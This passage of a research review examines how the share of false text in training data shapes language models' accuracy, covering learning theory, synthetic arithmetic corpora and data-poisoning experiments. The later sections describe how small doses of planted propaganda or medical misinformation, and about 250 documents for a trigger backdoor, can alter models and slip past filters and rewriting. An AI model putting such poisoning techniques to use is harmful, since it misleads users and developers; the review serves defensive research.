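Valid examples can show a learner that a candidate language is too small, but never that it is too large. Examples labelled as invalid can show that it is too large. In the integer game, the label "−1 is invalid" rules out the set of all integers.

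Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner given both positive and negative examples can achieve consistency and breadth together for every countable list of languages. The idea goes back to Gold. The learner picks the first language on the list that agrees with every label so far. Any wrong language ahead of the target differs from it in at least one string, and the learner drops that language when the label for that string arrives. Eventually the learner settles on the target and can generate all of it.

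Karbasi and colleagues found the same contrast for a program that must decide whether a given model ever outputs an invalid string. With valid examples alone, such a program exists only for lists on which a learner could name the target. With labelled invalid ones as well, it always exists. (They mistakenly offer the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and so on as an impossible case. A learner can name the target there, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually settles on the right number.)

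Both groups take their results as support for human feedback after pretraining. The results also bear on which pages to delete from the training data. An unmarked falsehood misleads the learner, but a page that states a myth and calls it false gives the learner a labelled invalid example. Such a page is also true, so a developer can keep it in a corpus of true statements. A filter that removes every mention of the myth would remove the label too. However, the proofs assume that every possible string is eventually labelled, and no team of annotators could do that. The proofs also don't show whether a real model learns from such labels as an ideal learner would. Finding out would take experiments with false text marked as false.

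### How much breadth can survive

The impossibility results rule out complete coverage, which is more than anyone needs from a chatbot. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measured partial coverage instead. Put the target's strings in a fixed order, k₁, k₂, k₃ and so on, and let O be the set of valid strings that the learner outputs over the whole game. Its lower density is

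lim inf (as N → ∞) of |O ∩ {k₁, …, k_N}| / N,

which is roughly the lowest share of the target that the learner can be relied on to cover as N grows. The 2024 algorithm has a density of zero in some games. Kleinberg and Wei built one that always makes only finitely many errors and has a lower density of at least 1/8. Later that year they raised this to 1/2, the highest guarantee possible.

Only strings that the opponent has not yet shown count, and an opponent who always shows the earliest unused string takes half of them, even if the learner knows the target from the start. The limit of 1/2 therefore has little to do with avoiding errors, and by this measure a learner can become fully accurate without losing any guaranteed coverage.

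But the measure adds up everything the learner produces in an endless game, and the learner keeps changing throughout. A developer stops training at some point and releases the model as it is at that moment. Kleinberg and Wei proved a less encouraging result for a learner that commits to one language on the list at each step. Their best method picks exactly the target infinitely often. On some lists, however, any such learner that eventually stays within the target must also keep returning to languages that cover an arbitrarily small part of it. Someone who stopped the learner at an arbitrary moment might get the whole target or a language that covers very little of it.

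Selecting data also leaves out true statements. Kleinberg and Wei's second paper of that year, *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, covers this case. If the opponent only ever shows a part of the target with lower density α, the learner can still become fully accurate, but the best guaranteed density is α/2. A filter that kept a fifth of the true statements would reduce the guarantee from a half to a tenth. The guarantee falls because the part shown might itself be a language on the list, so a learner that must avoid errors cannot safely go beyond it. Real models often can, because they have other grounds for ruling out that the part shown is the whole target.

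Mehrotra and colleagues proved that a learner can become fully accurate on every countable list if the share of false examples falls to zero as the data grows, even when infinitely many true strings never appear. If the share stays at some fixed level, however low, full accuracy is impossible on some lists. False examples harm breadth more easily, because on some lists an endless supply of them rules out any positive density even if their share falls to zero. Positive density becomes possible again if the opponent cannot show hard strings much too early, a limit that resembles the common practice of training on easier material first. These results favour cleaning data, but clean data alone does not bring full breadth.

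### Allowing a fixed rate of error

Real models never stop making mistakes, so Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) let the learner err forever in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, provided that its long-run error rate is at most β. They proved that for every β above 0 and up to 1, there is a collection of languages that a learner can handle at error rate β but at no lower rate.

In one example, errors can continue indefinitely while their rate falls to zero. The example uses a tree in which every node has two branches. The root holds one string, each node on the next level holds two, each node on the level after that holds three, and so on. Each language consists of all the strings along one endless path. When the opponent shows a string from some node, the learner can safely output the others there. Once the opponent has used them all, the learner must guess which branch comes next,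 and the opponent can always make that guess wrong. The first 100 nodes on a path hold 5,050 strings, so the learner can keep its errors to 100 or fewer in its first 5,050 outputs, or about 2%. After 500,500 outputs, the error rate is at most 0.2%.

In this hierarchy, allowing more errors does not always increase breadth. Panigrahi and colleagues describe one collection that a learner can handle with finitely many errors but only at zero density, and no permitted error rate raises that density. Their hierarchy also applies only to uncountable collections, whose members cannot all be put in a numbered list, because countable collections need no lasting errors. Arbitrary facts can create uncountable collections. If endlessly many people could each have any birthday, no numbered list contains all the possible worlds, so the 2024 guarantee does not apply. The monofact bound covers arbitrary facts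 of this kind.

### What carries over to real training

Much of this theory is far from practice. It assumes the learner has a list of possibilities that includes the truth. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) notes that most of the literature also sets no limit on computation. Success "in the limit" could require more text than anyone will ever write. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the chance of producing an invalid generator can fall exponentially with the number of examples, but the constants depend on the unknown distribution, so a developer cannot calculate how many examples are enough.

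The definitions of consistency and breadth also ignore how often a model produces each string. A standard language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so it can output any text when sampled at a temperature of 1. It therefore has full breadth and is inconsistent, whether it errs once in ten answers or once in a billion. The monofact bound is about how often a model errs, which is much closer to what a user would notice.

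Despite these objections, the impossibility proofs show that accuracy and breadth conflict even when every training example is valid, whether the examples are drawn at random or chosen by an adversary. The conflict arises because a model has to infer the line between valid and invalid statements from valid examples alone. Cross-entropy loss favours breadth, so any narrowing has to come from later training or from how a program chooses answers. The theorems don't show how much accuracy a developer would gain by removing a given share of false text. To find out, researchers have trained models on text in which they controlled the share of true statements.

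## Models trained from scratch on measured mixtures of true and false text

If a computer program writes the corpus, a researcher can set the exact share of true text, and a model trained on it from scratch has no other source to learn from. Krestnikov did this with mathematics problems, whose answers software can check. The problems cover multi-step arithmetic, factoring, solving equations and differentiation, and each comes with a step-by-step solution. The main models have between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters. Later ones have up to 3.08 billion, far below GPT-3's 175 billion.

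The main corpus contains 5,000 problems, each with one correct solution and one wrong one. One problem is to expand and simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, which gives 2x + 15. In one version, the wrong solutions contain random errors, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the other, the wrong solutions to all problems of a given type use the same false rule. If that rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the answer becomes 2x + 5. Krestnikov calls these errors coherent, and they stand in for myths, which everyone gets wrong in the same way.

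### Counting every possible error

A model that only matched its corpus would give correct and wrong solutions equal probability. To see whether a model does better than that, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the program could have written for a problem, and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions].

With equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, a share of 50% means that the model has no preference.

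An easier method is to compare the correct solution with just one wrong one, but this exaggerates the model's preference for truth. Suppose a problem allows five different errors, and a model with no such preference gives 50% probability to the correct solution and 10% to each error. The correct solution is then more probable in every one-to-one comparison, with 83% of the pair's probability (50 out of 60). In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct solution was more probable in 87.4% of such comparisons and had 77.6% of the probability against a single error. Against all possible errors it had 59.0%, which is nine percentage points above the 50% expected with no preference. The easier method therefore overstates the advantage three- or fourfold.

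The table gives the correct solution's share for the main corpus and for a second corpus in which each problem appears with only one solution, right or wrong.

| Parameters | Random errors, two solutions per problem | Random errors, one solution per problem | One false rule, one solution per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
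| 26 million | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

Small models can have low figures in the second column without favoring errors, because a model that can't do the algebra spreads its probability over many wrong solutions, whatever its corpus contains. Krestnikov checked this by training models on a similar corpus with no errors, where the ideal share is 100%. The largest model reached 99.7% and the smallest 64.1%. So a share above 50% is good evidence that a model favors the correct solution, but a share below 50% could have several causes.

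The correct solution had no advantage when the false solutions followed a single false rule. Its share in the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8%, and most of the shortfall from 50% came from length. The false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and each extra character lowers the probability of a text. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

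The contrast also appeared in a 418-million-parameter model with a more modern design, where the share was 56.3% with random errors and 49.7% with the false rule. Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose by replacing the names in Wikipedia paragraphs, using the same substitute for a given name each time, and mixing the altered paragraphs half and half with accurate ones. Similarly, the models gave the accurate paragraph the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

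These shares measure probabilities rather than the answers a user sees. When always choosing the most likely next character, the 86-million-parameter model trained on random slips solved 52.8% of the test problems, and the one trained on the false rule solved 35.5%. Even the 3.5-million-parameter models differed, solving 31.1% and 20.8%, respectively. Such a gap doesn't require any preference for truth, because random slips split their half of the probability among different wrong answers, while a false rule puts its half on one.

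### Lower truth rates

Krestnikov then added more wrong solutions for every correct one, again with random slips and 86 million parameters.

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Truth rate | Correct solution's share | Excess over the truth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 6.3 points |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 11.6 points |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 16.1 points |

The first share is lower than 59.0% because this test used a less strictly chosen set of problems. The correct solution's share falls more slowly than the truth rate. Krestnikov concludes only that the advantage does not shrink as the data gets worse. On solutions of equal length, the excess was 7.3, 7.6 and 11.4 points, but each figure is an average of only two training runs.

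When the errors in the training text follow one coherent rule, the model's preference depends on how often that rule appears. In Krestnikov's experiments at 3.5 million parameters, the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the true one in 53% of pairs when the false rule made up 50% of the corpus, 72% when it made up 60%, 85% at 70% and 90% at 80%. Comparing solutions one to one is fair here because the rule allows only one wrong solution per problem. A model that matched frequencies perfectly would switch even more abruptly, favouring the false solution in every pair once it made up more than half of the data.

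This implies that if a model picks the most likely answer, the benefit of cleaning its training data depends heavily on how much of the data is already true. If the relation is symmetrical, which the experiment did not test, raising the truth rate from 40% to 60% would lead the model to rate the correct solution as more likely in about 72% of pairs instead of 28%. Raising it from 90% to 100% would change the outcome in far fewer pairs. But a model that samples answers in proportion to their probabilities would benefit from every correction.

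### Why random errors lose ground

Krestnikov first explained the results by compression. Minimising cross-entropy loss is mathematically equivalent to finding the shortest code for a text. One correct rule covers thousands of solutions, while each random error has to be encoded separately. A false rule is as short as a true one, so it should do equally well. On this account, the more complicated a false system is, the worse it should do against the truth.

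The paper's first version, *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, appeared to confirm this. The correct solution won 46.6% of comparisons with one false rule per type of problem, and 88.3% with ten competing false rules. But ten rules also allow more wrong answers to each problem, which inflates one-to-one comparisons. Measured against all the wrong answers, the correct solution's share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. In another experiment, with models of 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% when the false rule contained 1, 4, 16 and 64 constants, respectively. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that complexity has a graded effect. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that coherent errors push the correct solution below chance, which was an effect of length, and that random errors are at a disadvantage in models of every size.

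The 55.6% result is hard to reconcile with the remaining claim. A rule with one constant is about as coherent as an error can be, yet the correct solution had an advantage over it at all four sizes. Krestnikov has no explanation for this and leaves open which properties of a false rule decide the outcome. It is safer to say only that consistent falsehoods usually do about as well as correct solutions in these experiments.

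A further experiment suggests that predictability matters more than complexity. Wrong solutions add an offset to the product a × b, and the rule for the offset varies by corpus. The offset may be random, or it may depend on the last digit of one number in the problem, which a model can learn, or on two or three digits, which is harder to learn. In one corpus it depends on all the numbers at once, and no model learned that rule. Except in the row for a single rule, the shares below are measured against the same set of possible errors, in models of 474 million parameters.

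| What determines the wrong answer | Correct solution's share |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| All the numbers in the problem | 54.8% |
| Three digits | 48.8% |
| Two digits | 49.2% |
| One digit | 43.4% |
| A single rule for every problem | 49.9% |

The errors in the second row follow a fixed rule, but the model never learns it, so they do no better than random errors. The correct solution loses its advantage when the model can at least partly predict which error is coming. The difference between the chance and one-digit conditions was just as large at 3.08 billion parameters (56.6% against 43.7%).

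The 43.4% is doubtful evidence of a preference for falsehood. When Krestnikov compared the correct solution only with the wrong answer that the digit selects, the correct one held 65% of the probability. Much of the remaining probability must lie on wrong answers that the corpus never gives for that problem, so the model seems to have learned the rule imperfectly. It may also have been less confident in the correct solution, and the two corpora did not contain the same problems.

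In the real world, false beliefs can usually be checked against other text. Krestnikov imitated this by adding steps that tested coherent errors against results from other kinds of problem. The correct solution then won 70.9% of comparisons at 3.5 million parameters, up from 47.2%, and 60.5% at 86 million, up from 51.4%. Krestnikov did not measure the correct solution's share against all possible errors, so the gain may be partly due to the artefact that undermined the earlier claims. If the gain is real, it is a reason to keep text in which false beliefs appear alongside contrary evidence.

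### Sources that tell the truth together

Unlike the solutions in Krestnikov's corpora, web text usually contains clues about who wrote it, so a model could learn that certain kinds of writer are more often right. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. In their account, the model groups these sources into a "persona", infers from the context which persona is writing, and continues accordingly. This would explain how a model can separate true statements from common myths without labels.

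The researchers tested the idea with equations signed by fictional authors. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and the researchers randomly chose one to count as true. They trained small models from scratch on equations by seven authors, A to G. In the training data, A, B and C used all four operators, but D, E, F and G used only the first three. In the first corpus, A and B nearly always used the true meanings, and C nearly always used the false ones. G was truthful on all three operators and D on none. The researchers wanted to see what the models would do when G or D used the fourth operator.

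The model extended G's truthfulness and D's untruthfulness to the new operator. In a second corpus, A, B and C were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap, so truthful authors no longer formed a group. With this corpus, the model generally gave false answers for G, although G had been truthful throughout. The author most similar to G in the data agreed with G on two operators but was wrong about the fourth, and the model answered as that author did. Both corpora contained every true meaning, but the second had no group of truthful authors to connect them.

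Both meanings of an operator are consistent rules, and Krestnikov found no preference for truth in that case. Here the author's name gave the model information that the content could not. But because Joshi and colleagues assigned the label "true" at random, their model cannot have learned anything about truth as such. It learned that some authors resemble each other, and it extended the false beliefs of an unreliable author as readily as the true beliefs of a reliable one. The task is also easy for the model, as they acknowledge, because each equation names its author and truthful authors agree about almost everything.

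A simple classifier trained on the model's internal values could also identify both the true and the false answer before the model had produced either, whichever author was writing. The researchers suggest that the model computes both answers and then picks one. If so, later training would only have to change which answer the model picks, without teaching it new facts.

Their results with a real language model also support this picture, but less strongly. They fine-tuned Alpaca, a 2023 chatbot from Stanford, on true answers to four fifths of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which concern unrelated facts. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10% and 7% respectively. Some of the gain may come from habits that suit this test, such as answering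 "no" to a question with a false premise. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers cut it to 31%.

### How a model comes to represent truth

Several groups have found that a weighted sum of a model's internal values can separate true statements from false ones, even across unrelated subjects. Researchers call the pattern of weights a truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked why training would produce one. They argue that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so a model that detects a false statement can better predict the next statement.

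Their artificial corpus makes the benefit easy to calculate. Each text contains two statements, such as the capital of France and the nationality of Churchill. With probability ρ both are true, and otherwise both get random answers. If the number of possible answers is very large, knowing which case applies lowers the loss on the second answer by

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

The entropy of a text's true-or-false label is 0.69 nats when half the texts are true, 0.50 when 80% are true, 0.06 when 99% are true, and zero when all are true.

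Small models trained with a truth rate of 99% memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, and they gave the correct second answer a probability near 1 even after a false first statement. A truth direction appeared only after about 7,500 batches, and quite suddenly. At about the same time, the models began to lower the probability of the correct second answer when the first statement was false.

Ravfogel and colleagues worked out the mechanism in the simplest version. After "The capital city of France is Rome", the model retrieves its memorised answer, Paris, and subtracts the answer in the text. The result is a vector (a list of internal values) that is short if the two answers match, because they largely cancel, and longer if they differ. A standard operation then rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies whatever else a short vector contains, including the memorised answer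 to the next question. The model is therefore more confident in its next answer after a true statement than after a false one.

The truth direction appeared later when more of the statements were true, but it still appeared when 99.9% were. It never appeared when every statement was true and all of the model's parts were trainable. The first statement no longer helped to predict the second, and in a related test the model learned to ignore the first. This is a problem for the proposal to train only on true text, because such a model might be unable to recognise a falsehood, for instance in a user's question. The problem may not arise in practice, because a corpus of true statements can still contain accurate reports of myths and lies, which might teach the model to distinguish true from false.

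In these experiments, "true" means the most common answer in the corpus. If most of the corpus gave Rome as the capital of France, the same mechanism would treat Paris as false. A truth direction of this sort helps with isolated errors, but not with errors that most of the corpus repeats.

The assumption that falsehoods cluster also needs better support. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled events as certain or not. About 2% of events were labelled "certain-false", and two events from the same article both had that label twice as often as chance would predict. But the label normally means that, according to the article, the event did not happen, so an article can contain two such events without stating anything false.

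Their test of Meta's Llama-3-8B, released in 2024, is more persuasive. The probability of the correct answer in a sentence about the language someone speaks was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to the model's internal values tended to raise the probability again. So the model had encoded the answers, but false context made it less likely to give them. It is unknown whether Llama acquired this behaviour the way the small models did, and Ravfogel and colleagues do not expect its mechanism to be the same.

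### Formal style as a sign of reliability

In practice a model must judge sources by their writing style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, such as two birth dates and two employers. They presented one set in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other in a different style. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B rather than training a model from scratch, so the model retained whatever it had learned about style from the web. They then counted how often it gave each version the higher probability.

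The newspaper version beat the novel version 64% of the time and the social media version 61% of the time. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers, and correct spelling beat poor spelling 60% of the time. These preferences are modest, since 50% would mean none, and they varied a lot by type of fact. Newspapers beat novels on 80% of birth dates but only 55% of employers. Newspapers still won even when the test sentences read like a novel. In the Pythia models, which differ mainly in size, the preference for newspapers grew with the number of parameters.

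Li and colleagues then tested where such preferences come from. They attributed facts to invented newspapers and varied how many neutral biographies agreed with each group of newspapers. When the biographies supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference. As the support became more uneven, the model increasingly favoured the group that most biographies agreed with, including on people whom no other biography mentioned. Training data that supported newspapers and novels equally erased the model's existing preference for newspaper style, and data that agreed with the novels nine times out of ten reversed it.

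So a model learns to treat a text's style as a sign of whether it agrees with other text. This is useful if well-edited sources are mostly right and mostly agree, because the model can then rely on them for facts that few pages mention. But it would also help a campaign that published the same falsehood in good newspaper prose.

More recent studies of conflicting sources place them in the prompt, so they show how trained models use signs of credibility, not how training produces that behaviour. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open-weight models and found that they favoured government and newspaper sources over individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently relied on the trustworthy source when sources contradicted each other. Llama models leaned towards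 whichever source came first, and GPT-4o often leaned towards the last.

### Which errors cancel out

Whether errors cancel out depends partly on how a model chooses its answers. *Transcendence* proves that if a model exactly matches a group of experts who all answer the same questions, and samples at a temperature of 1, its expected score is the group's average, so it can't beat the best member. Krestnikov's models do slightly better than their data, but at a truth rate of 20% they would still pick a wrong solution almost two thirds of the time if they sampled at that temperature. Most of the benefit comes from choosing the most likely answer.

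*Transcendence* gives an example outside mathematics, with chess models trained on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two models played at a level of about 1500, well above anyone in their data. The third did not surpass its players. The paper's explanation is that better players vary less in their moves, and by its measure the games of players rated up to 1500 were less varied. A weak player's blunders differ from those of other players, so a majority vote removes them. The remaining faults of a stronger player are presumably ones that many others share.

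Abreu and colleagues' explanation of how models could overcome shared misconceptions depends on experts writing mostly about what they know. In their simulation, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts. But the simulation drew each expert's errors independently, so it contained no shared misconceptions. The arithmetic experiment by Joshi and colleagues comes closer to testing whether models can overcome them, and in that experiment the model needed reliable authors to be recognisable as a group.

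Shared errors matter most to someone selecting data, and they are also harder to find automatically. Krestnikov points out that a filter looking for disagreement between sources would miss the errors they share.

The researchers changed one property of the corpus at a time, so their results are much better evidence of cause than comparisons between commercial models. But the corpora are artificial, and the measurements are hard to repeat on ordinary text. When Krestnikov tried to calculate the share for Wikipedia paragraphs with a single altered name, there were nearly 2,800 possible substitutes. Even a model trained only on the accurate paragraphs assigned the correct name 5.6% of the probability, where the ideal was 100%. The advantage over random errors may also depend on a model's design. It was barely detectable, at 51.2%, in a GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters, but clear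 in a Qwen3-style model of nearly the same size. Krestnikov makes no claims about production models, which are hundreds of times larger and are trained on many accounts of the same fact, some written to correct others.

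## False documents added to realistic training data, with and without warnings

Krestnikov's corpora were small and artificial. Other researchers mix false documents into ordinary web text, or train a finished model further on false documents. The dose is the number or share of false documents they add. Small doses matter most to a developer who selects data, because every filter misses some false documents and the developer needs to know how much harm those can do.

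### Small doses in pretraining

Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced one in every 100,000 training tokens (0.001%) with medical misinformation. According to the review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests stayed the same. If that is a relative increase, a model that had given 20 harmful answers in a hundred would now give 21. The prompts were designed to draw out harmful answers, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary patients' questions. A second review, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, concludes that developers cannot treat benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety.

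Alber and colleagues' remedy is a program that compares the model's answers with a database of medical relationships. It caught 92% of the harmful answers and requires no change to the training data.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text in which 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens came from short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They measured how often a model gave a new sentence praising the promoted company a higher probability than the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without planted text did so 52% to 55% of the time. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on ordinary conversations and safety examples that contained no planted text.

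The table gives the rise, in percentage points, over a model of the same size that had seen no planted text.

| Parameters | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.1% | After fine-tuning, 0.001% | After fine-tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
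| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

In the largest base model, increasing the dose a hundredfold less than doubled the effect. At the lowest dose, larger models look more susceptible than small ones, but much of the difference may be due to their seeing each planted example more often. Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest read some 52 billion tokens and the smallest 2.6 billion. The lowest dose, 0.001% of the training text, was therefore about 520,000 tokens for the largest model and 26,000 for the smallest. The planted text consisted of 40 different examples of perhaps 50 tokens each, so the largest model saw every example roughly 260 times and the smallest about 13 times.

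The number of false documents may therefore matter more than their share of the whole corpus. Souly and colleagues, whose work Graf and colleagues cite, found that about 250 documents were enough to teach a model to misbehave in response to a trigger phrase, whatever the size of the model or its corpus. False claims may behave differently, because ordinary text can contradict them but contains nothing that contradicts a trigger phrase. But if they behave at all similarly, a developer can't dilute them by adding good text on other subjects. More true text on the same subject would help, so developers need to measure truth rates subject by subject.

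The last two columns show that fine-tuning reduced the effect, which is better news for developers. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the largest about 14%. The trend across model sizes is tentative, since each score rests on 20 test items per pair of companies, and differences of two or three points could easily be noise. The planted claims were also preferences between brands, and fine-tuning on polite, balanced conversations might well weaken a preference without correcting a false date or a wrong dosage.

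Graf and colleagues also simulated how such text fares in a normal data-cleaning process. The filters passed 5.5% of web pages containing planted text, compared with 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their ordinary text. They removed nearly all pages of both kinds, but for reasons that had little to do with truth. For example, the quality filter passed a text claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia.

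Some developers go further and have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. When the researchers did this with GPT-4o-mini, the planted claim survived in 65.3% of 300 documents, compared with about 1% for strings of random characters. Rewriting removes text that looks odd, and a false claim in fluent English doesn't look odd. Rewriting could even make the claim more influential, because the researchers told the model to write in the style of Wikipedia, and Li and colleagues found that models tend to favour claims in formal prose.

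### When much of the text about a fact is false

False documents that make up a tiny share of a corpus may still be most of what it contains about one subject. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, studied this with continued pretraining, in which developers train a finished model on new text to update it. They chose 52 well-established facts, gave each a single false alternative (for example, that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest animal), and wrote about both versions in the styles of encyclopedias, news, forums and academic papers. They then trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters only on these texts, varying the share that were false.

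| Share of texts that were false | Share of answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, at most about 64% |

At every dose, roughly a quarter to a third of the answers matched neither alternative. The paper's abstract says that doses of 50% to 100% flip over 55% of responses, but its own results show this only from 90%. The errors in the documents were coherent, with one wrong answer per fact, and the models' answers followed the proportions in the text fairly closely. The models gave the true answer slightly more often than its share of the text, presumably because they had already learned it in their original pretraining. Even so, answers shifted most on concrete, common facts and less on specialised ones, so familiarity did not protect a fact from the false documents.

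The models also changed their answers abruptly, after keeping the original ones for a long stretch of training. With only false text, the shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Early on, the models could justify their new answers, for instance by saying that helium has four protons. Later the justifications broke down into repetition, but the models kept giving the false answers.

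TruthfulQA scores hardly changed, but its questions concern other misconceptions. HellaSwag scores fell sharply, and much more than in models that Churina and colleagues trained further without false text. The falsehoods therefore harmed general ability here, though at a dose far above anything a web corpus would contain.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, compared training on false capital cities with training on true ones, using MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters scored 4.4 points lower after training on the false capitals. A copy trained in the same way on the true capitals lost nearly as much, and the gap between the two was only 0.3 points. A developer could tell from the scores that the extra training had done damage, but not that the text was false.

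### From answers to decisions

Tian and Rizoiu mainly test whether a false answer leads to a false decision. They trained eight models on up to 1,000 statements per country that named the wrong capital, such as Berlin for France, and trained matching models on the same number of true statements. The dose was very high, with false text making up about 35% of the training tokens in the two smallest Qwen models. The corpus also contained 465 true statements about each of these capitals, so 32% of the statements about each one were true.

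Direct probes compared the probabilities of the true and false capitals after phrases such as the start of a simple statement about the country. At the full dose, the models assigned a higher probability to the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of these probes.

The researchers then used the same models in a guessing game. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model cannot see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city on the board that best fits the seven answers. The board and the rule don't depend on the model, so only its answers can change the choice. The table shows results for four of the eight models.

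| Model | False capital in direct probes | False choices in the game: true training | False choices in the game: false training | Correct choices: true training | Correct choices: false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

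Across all eight models, false training raised the share of false choices in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The rules of the game partly explain why the increase was so small. They can absorb one wrong answer, and the false capital normally wins only if three of the four answers that separate it from the true one favour it. But even before the rules were applied, the effect was weaker than in direct probes. The smallest Qwen model chose the false capital in every direct probe, yet on a single question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false side 42% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained copies.

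This may be because the false statements in the Qwen experiments came in five sentence patterns, which the direct probes resemble much more than the game's questions do. A model can learn to complete a sentence with "Berlin" without connecting the change to everything else it has learned about France and Germany.

Training on false documents also caused errors other than the planted one. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points while its false choices rose by only 10.3, so it often chose a city that was neither the correct one nor the planted one. If some of its answers point to Paris and others to Berlin, Madrid may fit the whole set best.

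The reverse problem is more worrying for anyone who audits a model by asking it questions. At half the dose, the truth rate for each capital was about 48%, and the two smallest Qwen models each still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smaller model switched from the right city to the planted one, and for 12 of the 18 in the larger model. The false statements had weakened the models' preference for the true capital without reversing it, and that was enough to change their choices in the game.

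### A story that outlives its number

Tian and Rizoiu's other case is a real piece of misinformation. In January 2020, police in the Australian state of New South Wales announced that they had taken legal action against 183 people over the season's bushfires and had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on text that included 100 passages from such posts, or 1.8% of the tokens. Over three training runs, they collected 36 answers to general questions about the fires, most of which didn't mention arson. Fifteen of the answers included a claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with one after neutral training text and three after corrected versions of the posts. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so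 a search for the false number would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

To find out which part of the posts was responsible, Tian and Rizoiu wrote passages that paired each number with each legal description. Passages with the correct number, 24, and the false wording "arrests for arson" led to arrest claims in 58% of answers. Passages with the inflated number, 183, and the correct wording about charges led to no arrest claims, though 42% of answers repeated the number. The percentages are rough because each condition had only 12 answers, but the contrast was large and appeared in all three runs. This implies that checking figures alone is a poor way to clean a corpus, because the passages with the correct figure still led to false claims about arrests.

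True text did not produce accurate answers either. After training on the corrected posts, the model gave a wrong number of charges in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as after the false posts (17) and far more often than after neutral text (2). It had learned to state how many people police charged, but not the correct number. The monofact theorems would lead us to expect this kind of invented detail, though here the model had read the right figure many times.

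The vaguer false impression that the number was large also persisted. As training went on, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3, mostly because the model switched to 133. The researchers then checked whether the number in each reply exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100, though the true figure exceeds neither. Wrong results rose from 78 of 96 to 86 even as 183 became rarer. Neutral training also raised these errors, to 68 of 96, so the posts explain only part of the total.

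### Repairing a model afterwards

Careful selection before pretraining would matter less if developers could easily undo the damage later. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, further training without the falsehoods did not undo it. After 2,048 more training updates on text that omitted the affected countries, the number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

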